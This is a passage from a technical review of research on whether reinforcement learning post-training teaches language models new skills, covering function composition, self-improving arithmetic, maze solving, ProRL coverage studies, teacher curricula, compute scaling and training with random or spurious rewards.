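Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that a model could do individual steps but not combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of text and gave them meaningless names. The function func_16, for example, removes adjacent duplicate letters, turning "hello" into "helo". Another function sorts letters alphabetically, so applying it next gives "ehlo".

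They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages:

1. The model wrote solutions to single-function problems with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 examples, so that it had to learn what each name meant.
2. The model then practised without definitions, earning a reward only for the right final string. Different versions practised on single functions, on pairs or on a mixture.

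The second stage used only some of the functions, and the test problems combined the others. The model had learned those functions in the first stage but had not practised combining them.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

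The model that practised on single functions reached about 90% on them. If combining functions required only applying each one reliably, it should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. It did far worse, so it must have lacked something else. Yuan, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify that model's responses to three-function problems. More than half of the responses ignored the composition entirely, and over a third misread its structure. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated responses that ignored the composition, and most of the remaining mistakes were in applying individual functions.

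Training on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised on anything longer than a pair. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. With reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown skills failed completely.

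The researchers gave the starting model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, it did well with enough attempts, and the trained model's lead shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. On five-function problems, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

A gap like this can widen even when both models could eventually solve every problem, so it is not the clear evidence of a new skill that Yuan, Chen and colleagues take it to be. If one model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 10,000, the gap grows from less than 0.1 percentage points at one attempt to 54 at 1,000, then disappears by 100,000. The result does show a new skill by the standard of 1,024 attempts. It also shows how the skill could develop. Sampling could already find solutions to pairs, and practising pairs made solutions to much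 longer combinations likely enough to find.

### Why the training method mattered

In the comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, both methods started from the same model and two-function problems, and both trained on the model's own solutions, selected or scored by a check on the final string. If training could only make existing solutions more frequent, as the elicitation argument holds, we would expect their scores to be much closer than 15% and 64%.

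The result does not show which feature of reinforcement learning made the difference. Reinforcement learning learned from incorrect attempts as well as correct ones, and it drew fresh samples after each small update, whereas the fine-tuning method drew one large set per round. In the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, training on correct solutions alone performed nearly as well as GRPO when the samples were fresh. Fresh sampling might therefore explain much of the gap here.

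Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar gap in a small model whose entire pretraining data they knew. The model learned to simplify strings of symbols by applying rewriting rules one at a time, and the researchers could check every rewrite. With rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. When trained with reinforcement learning instead, it went on to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples.

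Reinforcement learning first made the individual rewrites more reliable. The model then began to combine several rewrites into one valid step, which it reused on other problems. Fine-tuning also led to shortcuts, but many were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to selectivity, not to more exploration. This may be because an invalid shortcut sometimes reaches the right answer. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy the shortcut from those successes, while reinforcement learning also penalises it when it fails.

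They found the same main result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs. In 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that the original model rarely found in 1,024. The effect is therefore less likely to be limited to tiny models, although simplifying circuits is still an artificial task.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to combine skills if earlier training better prepares the model to do so. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught models single skills, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet and multiplying a letter's numerical code. In some training examples, they put random letters where the reasoning for an earlier skill would go, so that the models learned to continue after other reasoning.

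They then trained Llama 2 7B on its own correct solutions to problems that combined these two skills, which raised its accuracy from 16% to 72%. Without the random letters, the same procedure left its accuracy at 0%. The poor result for fine-tuning on string functions therefore doesn't reflect a general limit on learning from correct solutions.

### Whether any combination appears in the samples

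Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each but usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan, Chen and colleagues suggest that the training gave those models no incentive to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. Training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills transferred less well to combined tasks.

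But practice on combined problems is not always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that learned to evaluate and invert mathematical expressions. Even with these individual skills, the model improved from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains.

Qu offers a way to reconcile these results. Models that reliably perform every component skill can still fail to improve if they never sample a complete solution during training. A little supervised training on combinations can produce the first successes, and reinforcement learning can then improve on them substantially. The Llama model fits this account because it already solved many string pairs when given enough attempts. To predict what training will achieve, developers therefore need to know both whether a model has the component skills and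 whether it ever combines them.

Even successful training can leave a model better at some combinations than others. In Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, models trained on Countdown generalised to more numbers and to new arrangements of operations. They learned expressions that split into equal halves, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones. Expressions nested mostly on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), remained harder than others of the same depth. This suggests that the models reused smaller calculations but had not learned a rule that worked equally well for every arrangement.

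### Climbing from easy problems to hard ones

STaR's digit-by-digit progress in addition relied on a pretrained model and an answer key. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of progress much further without either. They first trained a randomly initialised network of 14 million parameters on two million correctly answered sums of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first.

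In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, and the researchers added its answers to the training set without checking them. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers had supplied answers only for sums of up to 16 digits.

No step in the training selected the correct answers, so selection cannot explain the improvement. After training on sums of one length, the model could usually solve slightly longer ones, and training on its mostly correct answers to those prepared it for the next length. This is good evidence that repeated generalisation can extend a skill far beyond the examples the model first learned it from.

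Harder tasks required filtering the model's answers. A model that had learned multiplication on numbers of up to five digits reached only 13.7% accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems after seven rounds of unfiltered training. Lee and colleagues then trained five models in parallel, kept answers on which at least four agreed and removed unusually short ones. By round 31, accuracy was nearly perfect up to nine digits by nine. A similar vote among three models extended the maze paths they could solve from 9 steps to 30. Without good filtering, errors at one level of difficulty caused more errors at the next until performance collapsed.

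Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per problem, so their experiment does not measure how rare correct 100-digit sums were at the start. Even if the starting model had got each digit right 90% of the time, it would have needed about 38,000 attempts on average to get all 100 digits right in the same answer. Proponents of elicitation could still argue that the labelled sums taught the model the procedure for adding a column, and that later rounds only extended it to longer sums. People also ordered the problems by difficulty, which these experiments showed to be crucial.

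### Mazes beyond the starting model's reach

Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, tested the starting model with many samples. They showed pictures of mazes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, and asked it for a list of moves to the goal. They trained it with GRPO on 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five steps, then tested it on paths of up to ten.

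The last column below is a separate calculation for a guesser that knows the path length and picks one of the four directions at random at each step.

| Path length | Starting model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, one attempt | Trained model, 1,024 attempts | Random guesser, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 29.9% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 100% | 63% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 41% | 22% |
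| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Shen and colleagues describe the results as decisive evidence that RLVR can create new behaviour. The trained model solved mazes that its starting version could not solve in 1,024 attempts. But the starting version did much worse than random guessing, so it must have strongly favoured wrong answers. Correcting that tendency could take less learning than acquiring the ability to plan a route.

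The trained model's results on five-step mazes are more convincing. It solved all of them within 128 attempts, whereas the random guesser would solve about 12%. Its lead over guessing was smaller on six- and seven-step mazes, and it solved none of the longer ones. It also improved on real maps it had not trained on. On trail maps, for example, its route score fell from 2.29 to 1.47, where 1 is the shortest possible route. On long questions about transit maps, accuracy rose only from 6.0% to 7.5%.

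The reward also gave the model more help than a verifier that checks only finished answers. It awarded points for each correct move before the first mistake, much like the scoring in the 30-move game. Shen and colleagues included this partial credit because the model might otherwise never have reached the goal early in training. The study shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do when the reward includes partial credit, but not that rewarding only correct final answers would have done the same.

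### The elicitation side's reply

Defenders of the elicitation argument can point out that the component skills came from earlier training. Models learned the string functions through fine-tuning and the addition procedure from labelled sums, and Abdulsalam and colleagues found that new strategies appeared only if pretraining had organised the basic rewrites suitably. Yuan, Chen and colleagues accept this dependence and do not claim that reinforcement learning would efficiently discover complex component skills from scratch.

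Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may also have been able to combine functions before the string experiment began, since it had probably seen a great deal of code with nested functions. Fine-tuning it on 116,000 single-function solutions could have taught it to stop after one function, and reinforcement learning may have partly removed that habit. The responses that ignored the composition fit this explanation.

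When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the next-letter and multiplication skills together in the usual format, it solved only 3.6% of problems that combined them. With random letters in the training examples, it solved 96.3%, without having seen any combined problems. Such a large gain from a change of format suggests that the model could already combine the skills but had learned not to. But the change added only about two points on each of the other two pairs of string and arithmetic skills, so format does not explain every failure.

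But counting component skills as the complete ability would credit a model with abilities it lacks, just as counting any probability above zero would. Every computer program combines a fairly small set of basic instructions, but someone can know those instructions without being able to write any program they choose.

A better reply is that natural tasks may require fewer new combinations of skills. Pretraining text contains many worked solutions that combine mathematical skills, so a base model may already have both the separate skills and some practice in using them together. Yuan, Chen and colleagues similarly suspect that studies such as the one by Yue and colleagues found no new abilities partly because the base models could already solve most of the problems with enough attempts. If so, the synthetic experiments show that self-training can teach a model new combinations, while ordinary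 mathematics benchmarks mostly test self-training on problems that require few of them.

*Composition-RL* (2026) comes closer to natural tasks by joining existing mathematics problems, so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. After reinforcement learning on pairs of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three on average, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. But because the comparison model could already solve some of these chains, much of the gain could come from greater reliability rather than a new skill. To show that training builds a new skill on natural problems, a study would need to test a combination that the starting model almost never produces, even though it can perform each part.

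## Longer training and larger training runs

Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall during a training run of 450 steps on 2,000 problems, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates on tens of thousands of problems. The limits that researchers found in 2025 might therefore come from short runs on small models rather than from self-training itself. Longer runs have widened coverage on some tasks and narrowed it on others, and some of the clearest gains relied on partial credit or a teacher's solutions.

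### Two thousand steps on a small model

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) prolonged the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU hours. A follow-up, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), lists five kinds of task: mathematics, programming, science, following instructions, and puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems.

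Long runs often stall because the model's attempts become too alike for GRPO to learn from the differences. ProRL used several measures against this:

- A penalty discouraged the model from moving away from a reference copy. The researchers periodically replaced the copy with the current model, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.
- They set GRPO's upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 gets no further push from a batch once it reaches 0.012, so a higher limit lets rare choices become common sooner.
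- They left out problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

Liu, Diao and colleagues report that the trained model beat its starting model across a wide range of pass@k tests. On some tasks, the starting model failed on every attempt while the trained model always succeeded. They conclude that long training can uncover strategies the starting model could not reach, though they tested only a limited number of attempts.

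ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on solutions written by R1. It can therefore test whether reinforcement learning extends that model's abilities, but it can't show which abilities came from pretraining. If the trained model solves a new kind of puzzle, it may be building on methods it learned from R1's solutions, and any old solutions it only repeats more often may also have come from R1. Distillation could also have hidden some of the original Qwen model's abilities, so a score of zero before ProRL doesn't show that the base model would have scored zero.

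### Where coverage grew and where it shrank

Wu and colleagues gave both models far more attempts: 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics problem, between 1,024 and 16,384 per Reasoning Gym puzzle, and 1,024 or 2,048 on other tests. They then counted the questions that each model solved at least once. These are the results for a later version of the ProRL model:

| Questions solved by | Mathematics | Other subjects |
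|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model solved 48 questions it had not solved before and no longer solved 175 that it had. Four other RLVR models with 7 to 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, although the net loss for the two largest was only 15 and 7 questions.

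The Reasoning Gym results varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points must have different colours, the trained model succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training had mainly made existing solutions reliable. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. The trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown on three tasks: one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a graph-colouring task with 20 points, and BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets.

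Some of the losses may come from lucky guesses that the trained model no longer makes. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. But 8,192 random guesses at an AIME answer would almost always include the right one. A valid plan or a valid colouring of 20 points is much harder to guess, so the gains on those tasks are more convincing than the loss on AIME.

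Wu and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by two stronger models, R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Training lowered perplexity on solutions to olympiad problems that only the trained model solved, but raised it on solutions to problems that neither model solved. For Sonnet 4's solutions to AIME 2024 problems in the second group, it rose from 8.76 to 14.91. Training on the problems a model can solve may therefore push it further from solving the rest, whereas training on short sums led to progress on long ones.

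Another experiment compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written solutions, using the same base model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and the same problems. Reinforcement learning reduced coverage on four of six mathematics tests, while fine-tuning maintained or increased it on all six. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0% for fine-tuning) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%). This base model could therefore reach broader coverage than it did through reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

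### A gain in coverage after 200 steps

A model can improve on BoxNet without long training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base for only 200 steps, all on mathematics problems. Its BoxNet score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024 attempts. This was a base model, so the result avoids the problem with ProRL's starting point. The 200 steps still involved a lot of practice, since each used 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 1.6 million attempts in total.

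On mathematics, coverage at 1,024 attempts mostly fell. Coverage on CodeContests, a programming test, moved in opposite directions depending on whether the training problems were all mathematics or also included 5,000 programming problems.

Cheng and colleagues argue that coverage can grow without any new strategy. In their mathematical model, as in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, training on some problems changes how often a language model uses each strategy in a fixed list on other problems. Suppose a model trying to solve a puzzle guesses 90% of the time, uses algebra 9.9% of the time and searches systematically 0.1% of the time, and only systematic search works. It has a 9.5% chance of solving the puzzle in 100 attempts. If training on other problems eliminates guessing and keeps the ratio between the other two strategies the same, the model searches systematically 1% of the time, and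 its chance of solving the puzzle in 100 attempts rises to 63%.

The list of strategies in this mathematical model is fixed, so the model cannot show that reweighting is what happened on BoxNet. It does show that a higher pass@1024 is compatible with premise 3, if the premise is about strategies rather than whole solutions.

The researchers also grouped solutions by strategy, using 240 questions and 16 responses per question from each model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, a much faster method. Sixteen responses are too few to establish that a strategy is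 new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would often not appear among them.

### More attempts at each problem

With 16 attempts per problem, ProRL's mathematics scores levelled off at about 3,000 steps and then declined. When Liu, Lu and colleagues continued training from that point with 512 attempts per problem, the scores began to rise again. They conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from too little exploration.

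They attribute this to small batches missing some correct solutions, which can then lose probability to the sampled ones. A solution with probability 0.01 is absent from 85% of batches of 16 but only 0.6% of batches of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small batches made some correct tokens less likely, while very large batches made every correct token more likely.

The simulation gave each token its own adjustable score, so it leaves out losses that occur because a network uses the same parameters for many problems. Larger batches might not prevent those losses. A mathematics score can rise just because the model becomes more reliable, so the improvement is better evidence that ProRL had stopped too early than that the model gained new abilities.

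### Partial credit when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, even with 512 attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a way round this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for these puzzles, so solutions in it could not have appeared in the pretraining text. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

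The starting model, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test case, made no progress. The researchers then trained the model in two stages:

1. They rewarded each program according to the share of test cases it passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 passing every case.
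2. They switched to rewarding only programs that passed every case. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The trained model solved the whole test set. The long wait is understandable because, at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the 768 attempts in each step would produce a correct program only about once every 13 steps. The sudden rise makes sense if one general method solves every puzzle in the family, since learning it on a few puzzles would let the model solve the rest.

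Here the model wrote every program and the test cases only scored them, so premises 1 and 2 hold from the instruction-tuned model onwards. Premise 3 fails by any practical sampling standard, because the model had not succeeded once in 12,800 attempts. Defenders of elicitation can still say that the model already knew how to track a pattern and only had to express that knowledge in a new language.

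Partial credit did not always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of test cases passed rose a little, but no program passed them all. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if the puzzles were the right kind. Pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the original family, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

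Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After training, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different behaviour, such as motion that repeats perfectly because of special starting conditions.

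### A curriculum with a teacher

Mathematics problems rarely come with test cases that can give partial credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained their first successes from a teacher model instead. Their method has three steps, which they ran three times:

1. Sample each training problem up to 256 times to find out how many attempts the current model needs.
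2. Have the teacher write solutions to a few problems that the model barely solves or just fails to solve, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Choose a range of difficulty that still includes some solvable problems, and train with GRPO.

A small rise in the success rate can restart learning. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases that probability from 0.16% to 15%.

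The study compared this curriculum with ordinary RLVR on five starting models. These are the shares of problems solved within 256 attempts:

| Starting model | AIME 2024: before / RLVR / curriculum | MATH-500: before / RLVR / curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% / 26.7% / 52.2% | 94.1% / 92.4% / 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7% / 50.0% / 60.0% | 95.4% / 95.6% / 96.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% / 36.7% / 50.0% | 91.7% / 96.4% / 94.8% |
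| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% / 36.7% / 60.0% | 73.6% / 55.4% / 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 16.7% / 13.3% / 20.0% | 78.2% / 84.2% / 85.6% |

With AIME 2025 included, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The full pass@k curves differ between models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 10.6 points with one attempt but was level with its starting model at 16 attempts, as we would expect from greater reliability. Llama still led its starting model by 14 points at 256 attempts.

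The curriculum violates premise 1 because another model, the teacher, wrote some of the training solutions. The teacher wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, and 60 to 103 over each trained model's full run. A model cannot learn much mathematics directly from so few examples, but it can learn how to use what it knows, as some password-locked models did from a single demonstration. The study compares only the three versions of each model in the table, so it cannot separate the teacher's effect from the curriculum's.

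The scores also need checking. One of the paper's tables gives Qwen2.5-7B 63.9% on MATH-500 with one attempt after the curriculum, while another gives 46.1%. The DeepSeek model, a reasoning model distilled from a version of R1, solved fewer AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts than the Qwen2.5-7B base model, possibly because the evaluation cut off long responses before they reached an answer. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the length limit.

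### How scores rise with compute

Khatri and colleagues studied longer runs more systematically, using more than 400,000 GPU hours in total. They found that a model's average success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, B was about 1.7. At that value, twice C_mid gives 76% of the possible gain, and ten times C_mid gives 98%.

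That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half stayed close to that curve. More compute with the same model and problems therefore brought smaller and smaller gains, even in a run several times longer than ProRL.

But the ceiling also depended on the training method. In an earlier version of the method, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer responses also raised it. So a plateau in one study can reflect a flaw in the training setup rather than a limit of the starting model. The starting model still mattered, since a larger one passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

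These curves track only average success, so they cannot show whether coverage grew. The models had also been fine-tuned on reasoning examples first, so the ceilings do not measure what self-training can achieve from a base model.

### What frontier models can show

Khatri and colleagues cite some figures on reinforcement-learning compute that developers of the most capable models had published by late 2025, several model generations ago. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Because the OpenAI and xAI figures are growth rates, we can't tell from them how much compute reinforcement learning used relative to pretraining. A tenfold increase could take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, or from 10% to 100%.

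Even if we knew the exact share of compute spent on each stage, we could not infer how much of a model's ability came from each. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into writing attempts, and a verdict of right or wrong adds at most one bit of information per attempt. For R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, that is at most about 660 kilobytes. This doesn't limit what the model could learn, because practice can build a large skill from little feedback, as it did for the network that learned Atari games. But we cannot treat more compute as a measure of new ability.

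Results on open research problems seem to be better evidence of new abilities, because the finished proof of a previously unproved theorem cannot have been in the model's pretraining data. The elicitation argument could still hold, because the base model might have written the same proof once in a million attempts. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts would take 100 billion tokens of sampling, and outsiders cannot run this test if the developer has not released the base model.

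Because the training data is unpublished, the source of the ability is even harder to trace. The pretraining text might contain a closely related proof, or all the steps in separate papers. Later training might include human solutions, solutions from earlier models or partial credit for unfinished work, so we cannot assume that premises 1 and 2 hold. The system may also have made thousands of attempts at the proof and used a proof checker to select the one that worked. In that case, the result would show what the model can do when correct answers are selected from many attempts, which is also how a base model's rare successes are found.

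A new proof shows that the whole process, from pretraining to the final search, can produce mathematics that people had not written down. To find out what self-training contributed, the developer would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts as the trained model, report how often each model failed, and disclose which solutions either had trained on.

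## Uninformative rewards and different base models

The gain from self-training depends on both the base model and the reward, and most studies report only their combined effect. To separate them, some researchers keep the same base model and make the reward less informative, even assigning it at random. Others keep the same reward and change the base model. These experiments test premise 2 of the elicitation argument, that the verifier only chose among solutions the model had already written. If a model improves even with random rewards, the verifier contributes less than premise 2 allows. The rewards alone also cannot explain the gain if two models respond differently to the same rewards.

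### Rewards that ignore the right answer

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
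| Wrong answer | Matching the most common answer, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding attempts by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The probability of a reward made little difference, since rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of attempts at random eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. When no attempt earned a reward, the score didn't change, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts.

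On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Most models outside the Qwen family did not benefit from uninformative rewards. The OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat under random and wrong-answer rewards and improved substantially only with correct answers. Llama 3 models mostly improved little or got worse. Researchers who test a new reward only on Qwen models can therefore credit it with a gain that almost any reward would have produced. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods on other families, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both methods consistently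 improved Qwen models but often failed to improve the others.

### What a coin flip can teach

In Beth's cookie problem, two of the eight attempts were right. If coin flips determine the rewards, about a quarter of the rewarded attempts will be right, and so will about a quarter of the penalised ones. The rewards would be the same if the correct answer were 600 cookies, so they contain no information about how to solve the problem. Any mathematics the model uses after training must have come from its parameters, from the text of the training problems or from its own samples.

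Shao and colleagues point out that a high success rate doesn't make the reward informative. If most of the rewarded attempts are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and GRPO pushes the two groups in opposite directions by equal amounts on average.

An uninformative reward can't have taught the model mathematics, but the training as a whole could still have built a new ability. The small network that learned to add 100-digit numbers, for example, trained on its own unchecked answers. To show that the Qwen gains are elicitation, researchers also need evidence that the model could already solve the problems with some easily accessible method before this training.

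### A habit of reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues found one such route. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote a short program, wrote what the program would print (10.816653826391969) and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't.

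Training with the random reward raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from words to code, on average across the rewards that changed its approach.

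The researchers then induced code use directly. Making the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" brought code use above 99% within 20 training steps and improved accuracy. The same opening sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

It also lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, from 41.6% to 22.2%. That model already wrote code in 92% of its answers, but it was right more often without code (61.5%) than with it (39.9%). Training moved it towards answering in words, and 94% of its gain came from problems where it switched from code to words. In both Qwen models, the training mostly changed how often the model used an approach it already had, as premise 3 predicts.

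Code explains only part of the gains from uninformative rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that wrong answers are often close to the right ones, so rewarding them reinforces mostly sound reasoning. Less repetitive output may also account for part of the gain.

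When the reward was for correct answers, by contrast, code use rose at first, then fell as the model's answers in words became more accurate. Because the two runs improved in different ways, the 7.7-point difference between the gain from the correct reward (29.1 points) and the gain from the random one (21.4) doesn't measure the verifier's contribution. The verifier may have been responsible for much more than 7.7 points of improvement in the answers written in words.

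### How clipping turns noise into a push

Random rewards should push the model in no particular direction, so something else must have made it favour code. The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* did not establish the exact mechanism, but in their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the clipping in GRPO.

Clipping blocks only the updates that would move a token's probability further outside its allowed range. With a range of 20%, a penalty can still lower a probability that has risen by more than 20%, and a reward can still raise one that has fallen by more than 20%. When rewards are random, clipping therefore tends to bring each token's probability back into its range.

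The effect is lopsided for likely tokens. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to rise above its range, which is impossible. It can only fall below the range and get pushed back up. A token with probability 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it on either side, so there is no consistent push. Over many batches, tokens that were already very likely become even more likely, which sharpens the model without a verifier.

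Shao and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off in three ways. Over 650 steps without clipping, some runs with random rewards improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. Clipping therefore made the gain reliable, but a run could still improve without it.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes work that found the clipping bias too small to act as a training signal and observed gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. Lower entropy could raise scores because a model that samples less erratically makes fewer accidental errors, but this effect would not require any specific habit such as writing code.

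### Training on one problem

An accurate reward can also contain very little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied to fill every batch. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

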